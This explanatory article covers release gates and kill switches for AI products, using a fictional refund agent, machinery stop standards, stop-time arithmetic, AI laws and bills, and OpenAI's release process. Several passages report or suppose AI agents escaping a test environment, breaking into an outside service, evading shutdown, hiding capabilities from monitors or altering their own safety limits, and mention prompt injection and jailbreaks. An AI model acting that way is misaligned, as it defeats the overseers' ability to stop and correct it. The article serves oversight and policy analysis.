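# Release gates and kill switches for AI products: what they require and how to test them

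## What release gates and kill switches are

A release gate is a decision point with stated criteria that an AI product must meet before its maker releases it, or releases it more widely. A kill switch is any mechanism that lets authorised people or monitors stop a running AI product or a chosen part of it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) traces the legal history of the power to halt a machine back to 1893, when the US Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control the train's speed. Perez argues that the lack of comparable rules for AI grows more dangerous as AI systems move from producing content to acting in the world.

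Issuing refunds is a modest example of such action. Suppose an online shop wants to put a customer-service agent on its website. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and acts through software tools. This one reads a complaint, looks up the order, checks it against the refund policy and pays the money back. The shop and its figures are fictional, but the decisions it faces are ordinary.

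### The model and the product

The shop rents its model from a supplier. The model is the trained network that turns a prompt into a reply, and running it to produce output is called inference. The product is everything the shop builds around the model: the written instructions, the link to the order database, the payment tool, the spending limit and the staff who watch the results. It also includes a credential, a password or digital key that lets a program use an account or service. Without the credential for the payment system, the model could still generate a reply promising a refund, but the product could not issue it.

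The same model can therefore be used in products with very different risks. In June 2026, as Perez recounts, the AI company Anthropic released a single model in two forms. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Test results for the bare model could not show whether either product was safe enough to release, because the products had different filters and customers. Likewise, even if the shop's supplier has tested the model thoroughly, the shop still has to test its own agent with the payment tool attached.

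A shop that builds on an AI product also depends on that product staying available. Three days after Fable's public release, a US government directive led Anthropic to withdraw both products from everyone. A shop whose agent ran on Fable would have lost the agent that day through no fault of its own. It would have needed a fallback (an earlier version, another supplier or people) to do the work while the product was down.

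### The launch decision

Before launch, the shop's managers write down what the agent must achieve. In a test on 2,000 past complaints, it may pay wrongly in no more than one case in 200. It may never pay more than $200 without a person's approval. Staff must also have shut it down within fifteen minutes in a drill, which is a planned rehearsal of a shutdown with measured results. Somebody must have the authority to refuse the launch if any of these requirements is not met, because the tests are a release gate only if failing them can stop the launch.

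The team sets out its reasoning in a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument applies only to that use. For example, a safety case for an agent that issues refunds of up to $200 does not cover the same agent once it can also cancel subscriptions.

After the agent passes the gate, the shop starts with a limited release, giving the new version to a small share of users under a rule for widening or withdrawing it. In this example, the agent serves 2% of customers for two weeks. The shop widens the release if wrongful refunds stay under one in 200 and withdraws the agent if they exceed one in 50. Each widening is another release gate, which the shop decides using live results.

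Testing before release can't catch every fault. Suppose an odd request that turns up once in 50,000 conversations makes the agent refund an order twice. The chance that it appears among 2,000 independent test cases is about 4%. A shop with 10,000 conversations a day would see it about every five days, and it would stop being rare once a customer posted the trick online. Because tests will miss faults like this, the shop needs a kill switch to stop the agent. It still needs the release gate, since a kill switch is used only after something has gone wrong, when some of the money has already been paid out. A kill switch that nobody has tried is also a good reason to refuse a release.

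### Stopping part of the product or all of it

One Saturday evening the trick gets out. The person on duty has several ways to respond, and they differ in how much they stop.

- **Throttling** slows the agent down, for instance to one refund a minute. Customers still get service and the losses continue at a lower rate, which buys time to find the cause.
- **Disabling one capability** takes away the refund tool and leaves the rest. The agent goes on answering questions about deliveries and passes refund requests to staff.
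- **Suspending an account** blocks the customers who are abusing the agent. That works while they are few. To the model's supplier, though, the whole shop is one account, and a suspension there stops the agent for everybody.
- **Rollback** replaces the running version with an earlier one. It helps if the fault arrived with the latest update and does nothing if the earlier version has the same weakness.
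- **Full shutdown** stops the agent altogether and hands its work to the fallback, which on a Saturday evening may be two people with a long queue.

The less the person on duty knows about the cause, the more they have to stop.

Commercial products offer similar choices. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, the Salesforce company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. However, a control's label may not make clear what it stops. The business-software firm ServiceNow gives administrators a status toggle for each agent, and switching it off prevents new executions from starting. A manager who used such a control on Saturday would still have to deal with the conversations already in progress.

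### The vocabulary of machine safety

Engineers developed much of the language of kill switches for presses, conveyors and robots. *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) defines an emergency stop as a function that a person triggers with a single action to avert or reduce a hazard. It must be available at all times and override every other operation, without impairing protective functions such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. The stop holds until a person resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine. For the shop, that last rule means that lifting the stop should return the agent to a release gate, where somebody checks the repair before customers deal with the agent again.

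ISO also requires that people be able to press the button without first weighing the consequences. This is hard to achieve in software. If the person on duty suspects that stopping the agent will leave 300 customers with half-processed refunds, they will hesitate. The remedy is to design the stop so that it cannot leave work half-finished. The standard calls the part of a machine that a given button controls its "span of control". MuleSoft's request, session, agent and account are four spans of control. ISO treats the emergency stop as a complement to guards and other safeguards and forbids using it as a substitute for them.

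A companion standard, IEC 60204-1, sorts stops by what happens to the power. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises the categories, and Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* applies them to robot arms.

- **Category 0** cuts the power at once.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to a controlled halt with the power on and then removes the power.
- **Category 2** brings it to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

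Immediately cutting power to a heavy, fast-moving machine can injure people or wreck the equipment, so Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations* recommends slowing such a machine under control before turning the power off. Category 2 does not qualify as an emergency stop, but it suits short interruptions. For example, OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, describes robots that stand still under power while a worker is close by and resume when the worker has left.

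All three stop categories have equivalents for the refund agent. Revoking its payment credential immediately is a category 0 stop. This may interrupt a refund after the money is sent but before the order record is updated, leading staff to pay the customer again. A category 1 stop accepts no new refunds, completes or cancels those in progress, and then revokes the credential. Pausing the agent without revoking its credential resembles a category 2 stop, and a faulty agent could send money again as soon as it resumed.

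The choice between the first two depends on the safe state, the condition in which a stopped system does no further harm, including harm caused by the stop. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to "come to a halt in a safe state", and Perez points out that instruments of this kind rarely specify what counts as one. For the shop, it might mean that the agent can send no payment, every refund is either complete or cancelled, and each waiting customer is in a queue for a person. A controlled stop reaches that state more tidily, but it leaves the credential with the agent for a few more minutes, so it is the wrong choice if the agent is draining the account quickly or working around its limits.

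Terms borrowed from machinery only partly fit AI agents. Perez places stops on a scale that runs from escalators to process plants, railways and finally AI agents. An escalator has one stop button, a process plant shuts down in sequence, and stopping a railway affects a whole network. With AI agents, no single party controls the whole system, activity halted in one place can continue in another, and the agent itself may work around attempts to stop it. A refund agent is closer to the process plant than to the escalator, because it has to be stopped in sequence and some of the consequences are in a bank's computers, where the shop has no stop control.

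### When the switch goes wrong

A kill switch can fail in two ways. In a failure on demand, it does not work when somebody uses it. For example, the manager presses the button and the refunds continue. In a false trip, it stops the product without a reason, and a few hundred customers with honest complaints get no answer. False trips can also cause harm, as with the escalator, where an unwarranted stop can injure riders.

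The control service, the software that carries the stop order, can also fail. In a fail-closed design, the product then stops. In a fail-open design, it keeps running, and nobody can halt it through that service. *Control Room*, OpenAI's November 2026 announcement of a system for tracking and stopping model workloads on its research infrastructure, describes a fail-closed design in which model output stops if Control Room goes down. The shop could choose a different design for each of the agent's tasks, such as having payments fail closed, because money is hard to recover, and letting answers about opening hours fail open.

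### Stop time

Stop time is the time from the start of harmful behaviour to the end of its last effect. It has four parts:

stop time = time to detect + time to decide + time to execute + time to finish work already under way

If harmful actions come at a steady rate, the damage follows directly:

harm ≈ rate of harmful actions × stop time × harm per action

Suppose that on Saturday the agent pays five wrongful refunds a minute, at $40 each. A monitor raises an alert after 40 minutes. The person on duty takes 30 minutes to decide, the stop takes one minute to execute, and payments already in the queue keep going out for another ten minutes. Stop time is 81 minutes, and the shop has paid 405 wrongful refunds, worth $16,200.

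An instantaneous switch would have saved $200 of that. Halving the time to detect would have saved $4,000. Throttling would have saved even more. If the alert had automatically cut wrongful refunds to one a minute while the person on duty decided what to do, the loss would have been $9,640. These figures assume a steady rate of wrongful refunds, which understates the loss when a trick spreads online, because the later minutes cost more than the early ones. They also leave out the harm the stop does to customers who were owed money, which a fair comparison should include.

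Published figures often cover only one of the four parts. OpenAI states that Control Room halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, which covers only the time to execute. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that a research process may keep running after it loses access to the model, and that OpenAI has disclosed no independent benchmark results for the system. The figure also does not apply to OpenAI's products. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the company's external services run on separate infrastructure with its own means of taking a model down.

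Deciding to stop can take far longer than 35 seconds. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* describes a September 2026 incident in OpenAI's research systems. Monitoring caught an agent about 15 minutes after it had reached an outside service, a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, and the run stopped only after about two and a half hours. In February 2026 a man's clothing caught in an escalator at a station near Boston, and he died ten days later. The hazard was in plain view and the stop button was within reach, but Perez reports that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator.

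A company can shorten the time to decide by making a pause the default when nobody is sure. At OpenAI, teams that receive a serious alert must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A monitor that stops the product automatically would reduce the time to decide to nearly zero, and Axios reports that OpenAI wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues. However, every false alarm would then stop the product too.

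### Kinds of evidence

A kill switch that works on launch day may not work a year later. For industrial robots, OSHA advises employers to keep checking stopping performance after installation and to keep records of the tests. AI products change faster than industrial robots, so the age of the evidence that a kill switch works matters as well as the type of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
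|---|---|---|
| Legal texts and standards | Which duties apply, and to whom | Whether anyone has met them |
| Tests before release | How the product behaves on cases the testers chose | Users and attackers nobody foresaw |
| Limited release | Error rates with real users | Rare faults, and faults that appear only at full scale |
| Engineering analysis | Which activity a stop covers, and which faults would defeat it | Whether staff would use it in time |
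| Drills | Measured times to decide, execute and finish | How long an unexpected fault would go undetected |
| Real shutdowns | How a stop worked under pressure | How often it would work again |
| Surveys and incident records | Patterns across many products | True rates, since many incidents go unreported |
| Audits | Whether the company's claims survive an outsider's check | Anything beyond the auditor's access |

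## What laws and standards require

The shop with the refund agent set its own release gate and built its own kill switch, but the law would have required little of either. Most legal texts on AI deal with either release gates or kill switches. Many are voluntary, apply only to the largest developers, or are not yet in effect.

### Deciding whether to release

No federal law in the United States requires a company to get approval before it releases a new general-purpose AI model. Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs officials to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a company may give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The relevant section expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence, permit or "preclearance", meaning government approval before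 release. Perez points out that the order also does not specify who may halt a model that is already in use.

Voluntary agreements can still delay a release. In June 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request, which was based only on such agreements.

Two state laws apply to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both require developers to report critical safety incidents. These include cases where a model, outside testing, deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Neither law authorizes anyone to interrupt the model during or after such an incident. Perez describes state AI laws generally as requiring reporting, assessment or disclosure. A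 developer can meet all of these requirements and still release the model, so they are not a release gate.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to withholding, restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model if they do not find its systemic risks acceptable. However, each company judges for itself whether its model's risks are acceptable. Under the AI Act itself, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

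The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also focus on the period before release. All three companies commit to delaying or withholding development or deployment under certain conditions. Perez finds nothing in the policies about stopping a model that is already running.

### Being able to stop

The AI Act requires a kill switch for high-risk systems, a category that includes many used in hiring, education and law enforcement. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. Under Article 14(4)(e), the provider must build the system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The provider must assess the oversight measures in the technical documentation before selling the system and explain them in the instructions for use. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, assigns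 the overseers, and no public authority has the power to press the button.

This requirement does not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The nearest US counterpart, the AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary. NIST, the US standards agency, published it in January 2023. Under Manage 2.4, an organisation should have mechanisms "in place and applied" to supersede, disengage or deactivate an AI system, so a written plan alone is not enough. Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard, a company policy, is more specific about timing. It requires developers to describe their rollback plan and their support for turning features off, including how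 long each takes to reach every endpoint. Those figures would help a company estimate how long a stop would take.

South Korean law lets government agencies order an emergency shutdown but does not require companies to build in a shutdown function. Article 60 of the 2020 Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization allows the head of any central government agency to require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The science minister, however, can only recommend that companies adopt the shutdown function. Perez doubts that the power to order a shutdown would work in an actual emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government with no dedicated body to support it. Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, adds no power to stop a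 running system, though it provides for funding research into how emergency shutdown might work.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of very large models to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown" of a model, its training and every derivative under their control. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would shut a model down, and to take into account the risk that doing so would disrupt critical infrastructure. In 2026 Newsom ordered an expert panel to consider a kill switch, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026).

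| Text | Decision before release | Means of stopping | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Provider must document oversight measures before sale | Required in high-risk systems | Enacted, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Company judges whether risks are acceptable | Withdrawal or recall by the company | Voluntary, published July 2025 |
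| US Executive Order 14,409 | Voluntary government access, no approval needed | None | In force |
| California SB 53 | Reporting duties, no approval needed | None | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Reporting duties, no approval needed | None | Takes effect January 2027 |
| NIST Manage 2.4 | None | Recommended | Voluntary, published January 2023 |
| Korea, Article 60 | None | Agencies can order a shutdown, but companies need not build one in | In force |

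### How many rules are binding

Perez compared forty AI-governance instruments, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop an AI system or service, or to make stopping possible. They are the EU AI Act, Korea's two framework acts, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, two sets of Chinese measures and California's AI Transparency Act.

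Three of these seven (the EU act, Korea's older act and Vietnam's law) provide a way to stop an AI system in operation. The other four act on a service or on someone's right to use it. For example, California's AI Transparency Act requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has modified the system so it can no longer disclose the origin of its output, but other customers can keep using the system.

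Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibilities more completely than the other national instruments. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The authorities can also require a suspension. China's 2026 measures on human-like AI services require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit functions or stop the service, and add a duty to store the records as evidence.

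None of the forty instruments fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may resume. Coordination is difficult because several companies may control parts of the same agent. For example, if the shop's supplier stopped the model, the shop's own program could still issue refunds the model had already requested.

The ratio of seven to forty depends partly on how Perez counts. Thirteen of the instruments are state laws on companion chatbots that all address users in distress. Counting them as one entry would reduce the total to 28. Perez also excludes laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, even though Texas, for example, can suspend the authorisation of an unsafe self-driving vehicle. The survey therefore supports a claim only about AI-specific law, and governments can still stop AI products under other laws, as the US government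 did when it used export controls against Fable 5.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the US House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. Perez identifies it as the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation. The bill covers stopping AI systems and contains no release gate.

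**Who is covered.** A company is covered if it meets three conditions. It must operate a covered AI system or a product that incorporates one, it must offer the technology to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar, and it and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. An AI system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and then every year. Companies that provide the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

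The bill would not cover the refund shop, but it might cover the shop's supplier. According to Ted Lieu's office, the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which users can download, modify and run on their own computers.

**The four capabilities.** The Secretary would make a rule requiring each covered company to maintain the technical capability to:

- stop inference;
- terminate users' access;
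- suspend access for an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as risking a covered incident or a breach of the law or the terms of service;
- shut the technology down.

The list does not require rehearsing any of these actions, and the bill sets no maximum time for a stop to take effect. Within 180 days of enactment, the department would publish voluntary standards for shutting down AI systems. These standards would be due 90 days after the rule.

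**Graduated measures.** The bill lists milder responses separately, and the Secretary must consider them but need not adopt them. They include throttling inference, user access or computing power, disabling a single capability, and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Some public descriptions of the bill present some of these measures as requirements. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, describes the ability to throttle as a requirement. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* also lists disabling individual capabilities as a requirement for companies. Under the bill's text, a company might have to build only the four stops, none of which slows a whole system down or disables one faulty function while leaving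 the rest running.

**Covered incidents.** The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that one of four things had happened outside structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
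- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill's examples of lost control include a system that alters its safety restrictions without permission and one that gains unauthorised access to its own weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. The definition sets no minimum level of harm, so if the refund agent ran on a covered model and raised its own $200 limit, that might count as lost control. Any order would still have to be proportionate.

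The definition is narrow in other respects. Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tom's Hardware points out that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power, because the bill excludes testing. Lieu's office also cites the Fable 5 withdrawal. The government justified that action by citing a demonstrated way around the model's safeguards, which would not clearly meet any of the four definitions unless somebody had used it to cause harm. An order also requires an incident that has already occurred, not just a credible risk of one.

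**Orders and preservation.** Under the bill, the Secretary would act through CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would keep control of its own servers and would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (automatic records of its operation), notify users where practicable and confirm compliance. Preservation would let investigators study the failure, but it would also leave the model capable of running again after a shutdown. The bill contains no test for lifting an order and no conditions for restarting the system.

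The Secretary might also learn of an incident late, because a company would have 15 days to report one after becoming aware of it. The shop's Saturday incident, by comparison, lasted 81 minutes.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order the Secretary has issued, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would then have five days to answer. If the Secretary did not answer, the petition would count as refused. A company that petitioned at the last moment could therefore wait seven days for a decision. Companies could also seek review in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

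**Penalties.** A violation could cost up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it breaches the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company at the $500 million revenue threshold would owe a full year's revenue from the technology after 25 days. However, the bill forgives a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed when needed because of an unnoticed software fault could apparently avoid a penalty by repairing it within that period, even if the failure had already caused harm. Because the bill doesn't require rehearsals, the company might first discover the fault during an emergency.

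### Where the bills stand

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917 in the US House of Representatives) is not law. By early October it was with the Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection. On November 12, *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) still treated it and similar measures as proposals.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require any advanced AI model to have a kill switch before it is sold in the United States. The developer, not the government, would decide when to use it. On September 16, Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to advance the bill, but Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A single objection is enough to block a unanimous consent request, but it does not defeat the bill.

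The Stop Rogue AI Act would ask NIST to develop guidelines for tracking agents, verifying who built them, monitoring their actions and deciding whether their uses are acceptable, but it would not require a release gate or a kill switch. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced it on September 9 and had not formally introduced it a week later, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Tracking agents would help a kill switch work, because a company cannot stop an agent it does not know it is running. The Frontier Act, introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. The Secretary could use that power before harm occurred, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act requires an incident first.

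### Who should hold the power to stop

Lieu and Moran argue that the government needs clear authority and an established procedure before the next emergency. Their main evidence is the Fable 5 withdrawal, for which the Commerce Department had to adapt an export law. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's similar view that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for when, or by what standard, to use it. Even Anthropic, which contested the directive, accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process. On this view, rejecting the bill would leave the government's existing power in place without rules.

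Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank, expects a statutory kill switch to do more harm than good. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he argues that officials are unlikely to use it quickly enough against a cyber intrusion and far more likely to misuse it. He considers such a switch extraordinarily dangerous if abused, because AI systems carry information and speech. The article compares the bill with a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its supporters abandoned partly because of similar fears about speech and creating a single point of failure.

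To limit misuse, the bill requires orders to be proportionate, makes the Secretary report them to Congress, and allows a court to review them. These protections mostly operate after the product has stopped, so a wrongful order could still interrupt a service for days. The bill offers no compensation to the company or its customers.

Thierer also worries that companies would treat the legal minimum as a target and stop competing on safety, which he calls "a sort of false baseline of safety". This is plausible because the bill does not require rehearsals, so a company could comply with a switch it had never tried. But that is also a reason to add drills and time limits to the bill. The concern would justify having no mandate only if companies would do better without one. Thierer's evidence for that is an analogy with the US drone industry, where he argues that years of approvals and paperwork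 held back useful services.

Leaving the shutdown decision with developers, as Kennedy proposes, would reduce the danger of government misuse, and developers understand their own systems best. But they earn money while the product runs, which gives them a reason to delay a shutdown when the evidence is unclear. Paul's objection to the mandate applies regardless of who controls the switch. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The revenue and computing thresholds in the House bill would exclude most such products, though a hospital that relied on a covered model could still lose it in a shutdown.

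Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who uses the switch, what it shuts off and when its use is justified. The House bill gives the switch to the Secretary of Homeland Security but is less clear on the other two questions. "Shut down such technology" could mean withdrawing one product or every service built on a model, and a goal that the developer "did not intend" could describe either a dangerous escape or a common software fault.

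A national power also has limited reach. Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the UK government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026. The headline refers to superintelligences created in the US, which a switch in Britain would not control. Thierer makes a related point about American law and Chinese systems. Britain has export controls that could cover AI, but Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* explains that their main purpose is to stop high-risk technology from leaving the country. They would do little against a dangerous model from abroad.

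### From a legal duty to a working switch

A law can impose a duty to maintain a kill switch, but it cannot show that the switch works. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) consider stopping an AI system by cutting its electricity. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do this both swiftly and lawfully. Even a valid order might fail because officials might not know where the system was running, or because backup generators might keep it going. They argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

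Feldgoise and colleagues list what an official would need to know before issuing a useful order: where the incident originates, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to reach them. The official would also need a way to verify that the stop had worked. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the government to check compliance through an audit, an inspection or a similar review. The bill requires this check only after a company reports carrying out an emergency order, by which time people would already have had to rely on the switch.

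## Tests and decisions before release

Very few laws set a release gate for AI products, so companies write their own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes one in enough detail to follow each step. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The refund shop has far less at stake, but its gate needs the same steps.

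### Intended use, misuse and criteria

A gate starts from a description of what the product is for and how people might misuse it. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, advise developers to list reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses, and to check that list whenever they make a go/no-go decision. The shop intends its agent to pay refunds that customers are owed. Some customers will claim refunds for goods that arrived intact. Others may hide instructions to the agent in a complaint, which is called prompt injection. The agent may also overpay customers who make honest claims.

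OpenAI makes the same distinction between a malicious user and a misaligned model, one that acts against what its developers or users want. The two require different safeguards. For example, checking customers' identities deters fraud but doesn't stop an agent from misreading the refund policy.

The team should then set a criterion for each risk on the list before seeing any results. Otherwise, a team that hoped for no more than five wrongful payments and got twelve can easily persuade itself that fifteen would have been acceptable.

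OpenAI's framework does this in part. It sets two thresholds for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High threshold makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold could open a new route to severe harm, so the safeguards must be in place during development too. For its automated tests, OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model has reached a threshold. But the final finding also depends on overall judgement, and the framework doesn't quantify its requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Some judgement is unavoidable because a test can be faulty, but it also makes it possible to argue for releasing a borderline model.

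The release criteria should include a working kill switch. Barrett and colleagues list the means of deactivating a system among the controls to check at a go/no-go decision. The shop, for example, requires staff to shut the agent down within fifteen minutes in a drill. This requirement would be better if it also stated what must have stopped by then, including payments already in the queue.

OpenAI's framework does not require a rehearsed shutdown, but it suggests measuring how fast staff detect and act on misuse, and how fast they fix a newly discovered jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's refusals). The 2025 revision lowered the priority of safety drills in favour of having OpenAI's own testers continuously attack the safeguards. These attacks can show whether a safeguard holds, but not how long people take to stop the product if the safeguard fails.

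### Capability tests and safeguard tests

A capability test measures what a determined person could get the model to do, so testers remove obstacles. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software available. It runs automated tests first, then checks their findings with "deep dives" such as laboratory studies or red-teaming (testers acting as attackers). OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out.

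Safeguard tests examine the model with its protections in place. For each way the model could lead to severe harm, OpenAI chooses safeguards, a way to measure them and a level they must reach. Testers might measure how much effort it takes to get past the model's refusals, or run a deliberately hostile agent and count how many of its harmful actions the monitors catch. OpenAI used to rerun the capability tests with the safeguards switched on, an approach it now calls flawed. A rerun shows only whether the safeguards hold against the test questions, which is much easier than holding against a person who keeps looking for a way around them.

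The shop can run both kinds of test in a copy of its systems with no real money. In the capability test, it removes the $200 limit and sees how large a refund a skilled tester can persuade the agent to issue. In the safeguard test, it restores the limit and checks that the payment system rejects the agent's request for a $201 refund. If the limit is enforced only by the agent's written instructions, the safeguard test will probably fail.

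### The report and the people who decide

OpenAI's staff record the results in two documents. The Capabilities Report covers the automated tests and anything that affects how to interpret the results. The Safeguards Report lists the ways the release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work, the risk that remains and the limits of the evidence. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reads both. It can recommend release, ask for more testing or propose stronger safeguards.

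Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a person they designate makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can decide without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The board can therefore overrule the person with the strongest commercial reasons to release, but the framework does not require the committee to review every decision.

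The framework applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also applies to agents that substantially extend what AI can do, even if only employees use them, and to existing models when a major new feature makes the earlier reports out of date. The shop needs a similar list of changes that require the agent to pass the release gate again. The list should include permission to cancel subscriptions and a new model from the supplier.

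OpenAI notes that its two reports parallel those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set their own policies, so each company judges its own models.

OpenAI's policy is changing. In May 2026 the company published a separate document on how its practices fit Californian and European rules, and OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation. In August it announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It does not appear to have replaced the April 2025 version yet, although its practices have changed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, describes one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release, and mentions new safety cases.

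### Exceptions and conditions

Gates also need a rule for exceptions, because people will ask for them. The shop could record which manager approved each exception and why, and have it expire after a month so that it doesn't become the new criterion.

Under its framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions. Its requirements are also not fully fixed in advance, because they can change in response to a rival's release.

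Approval can come with conditions, such as a spending cap, a restricted group of users, or a limited release with a rule for withdrawing it. Each condition needs someone to enforce it, because a $200 cap that any engineer can raise doesn't make the product safer.

### GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in GPT-6 Astra, which was then unreleased. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human guidance.

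OpenAI's framework required the company to halt development in this situation until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. The framework contained no such standard, and OpenAI had expected to update it before any model got that far. Rather than halt fully, the company paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports, while some work that met them continued.

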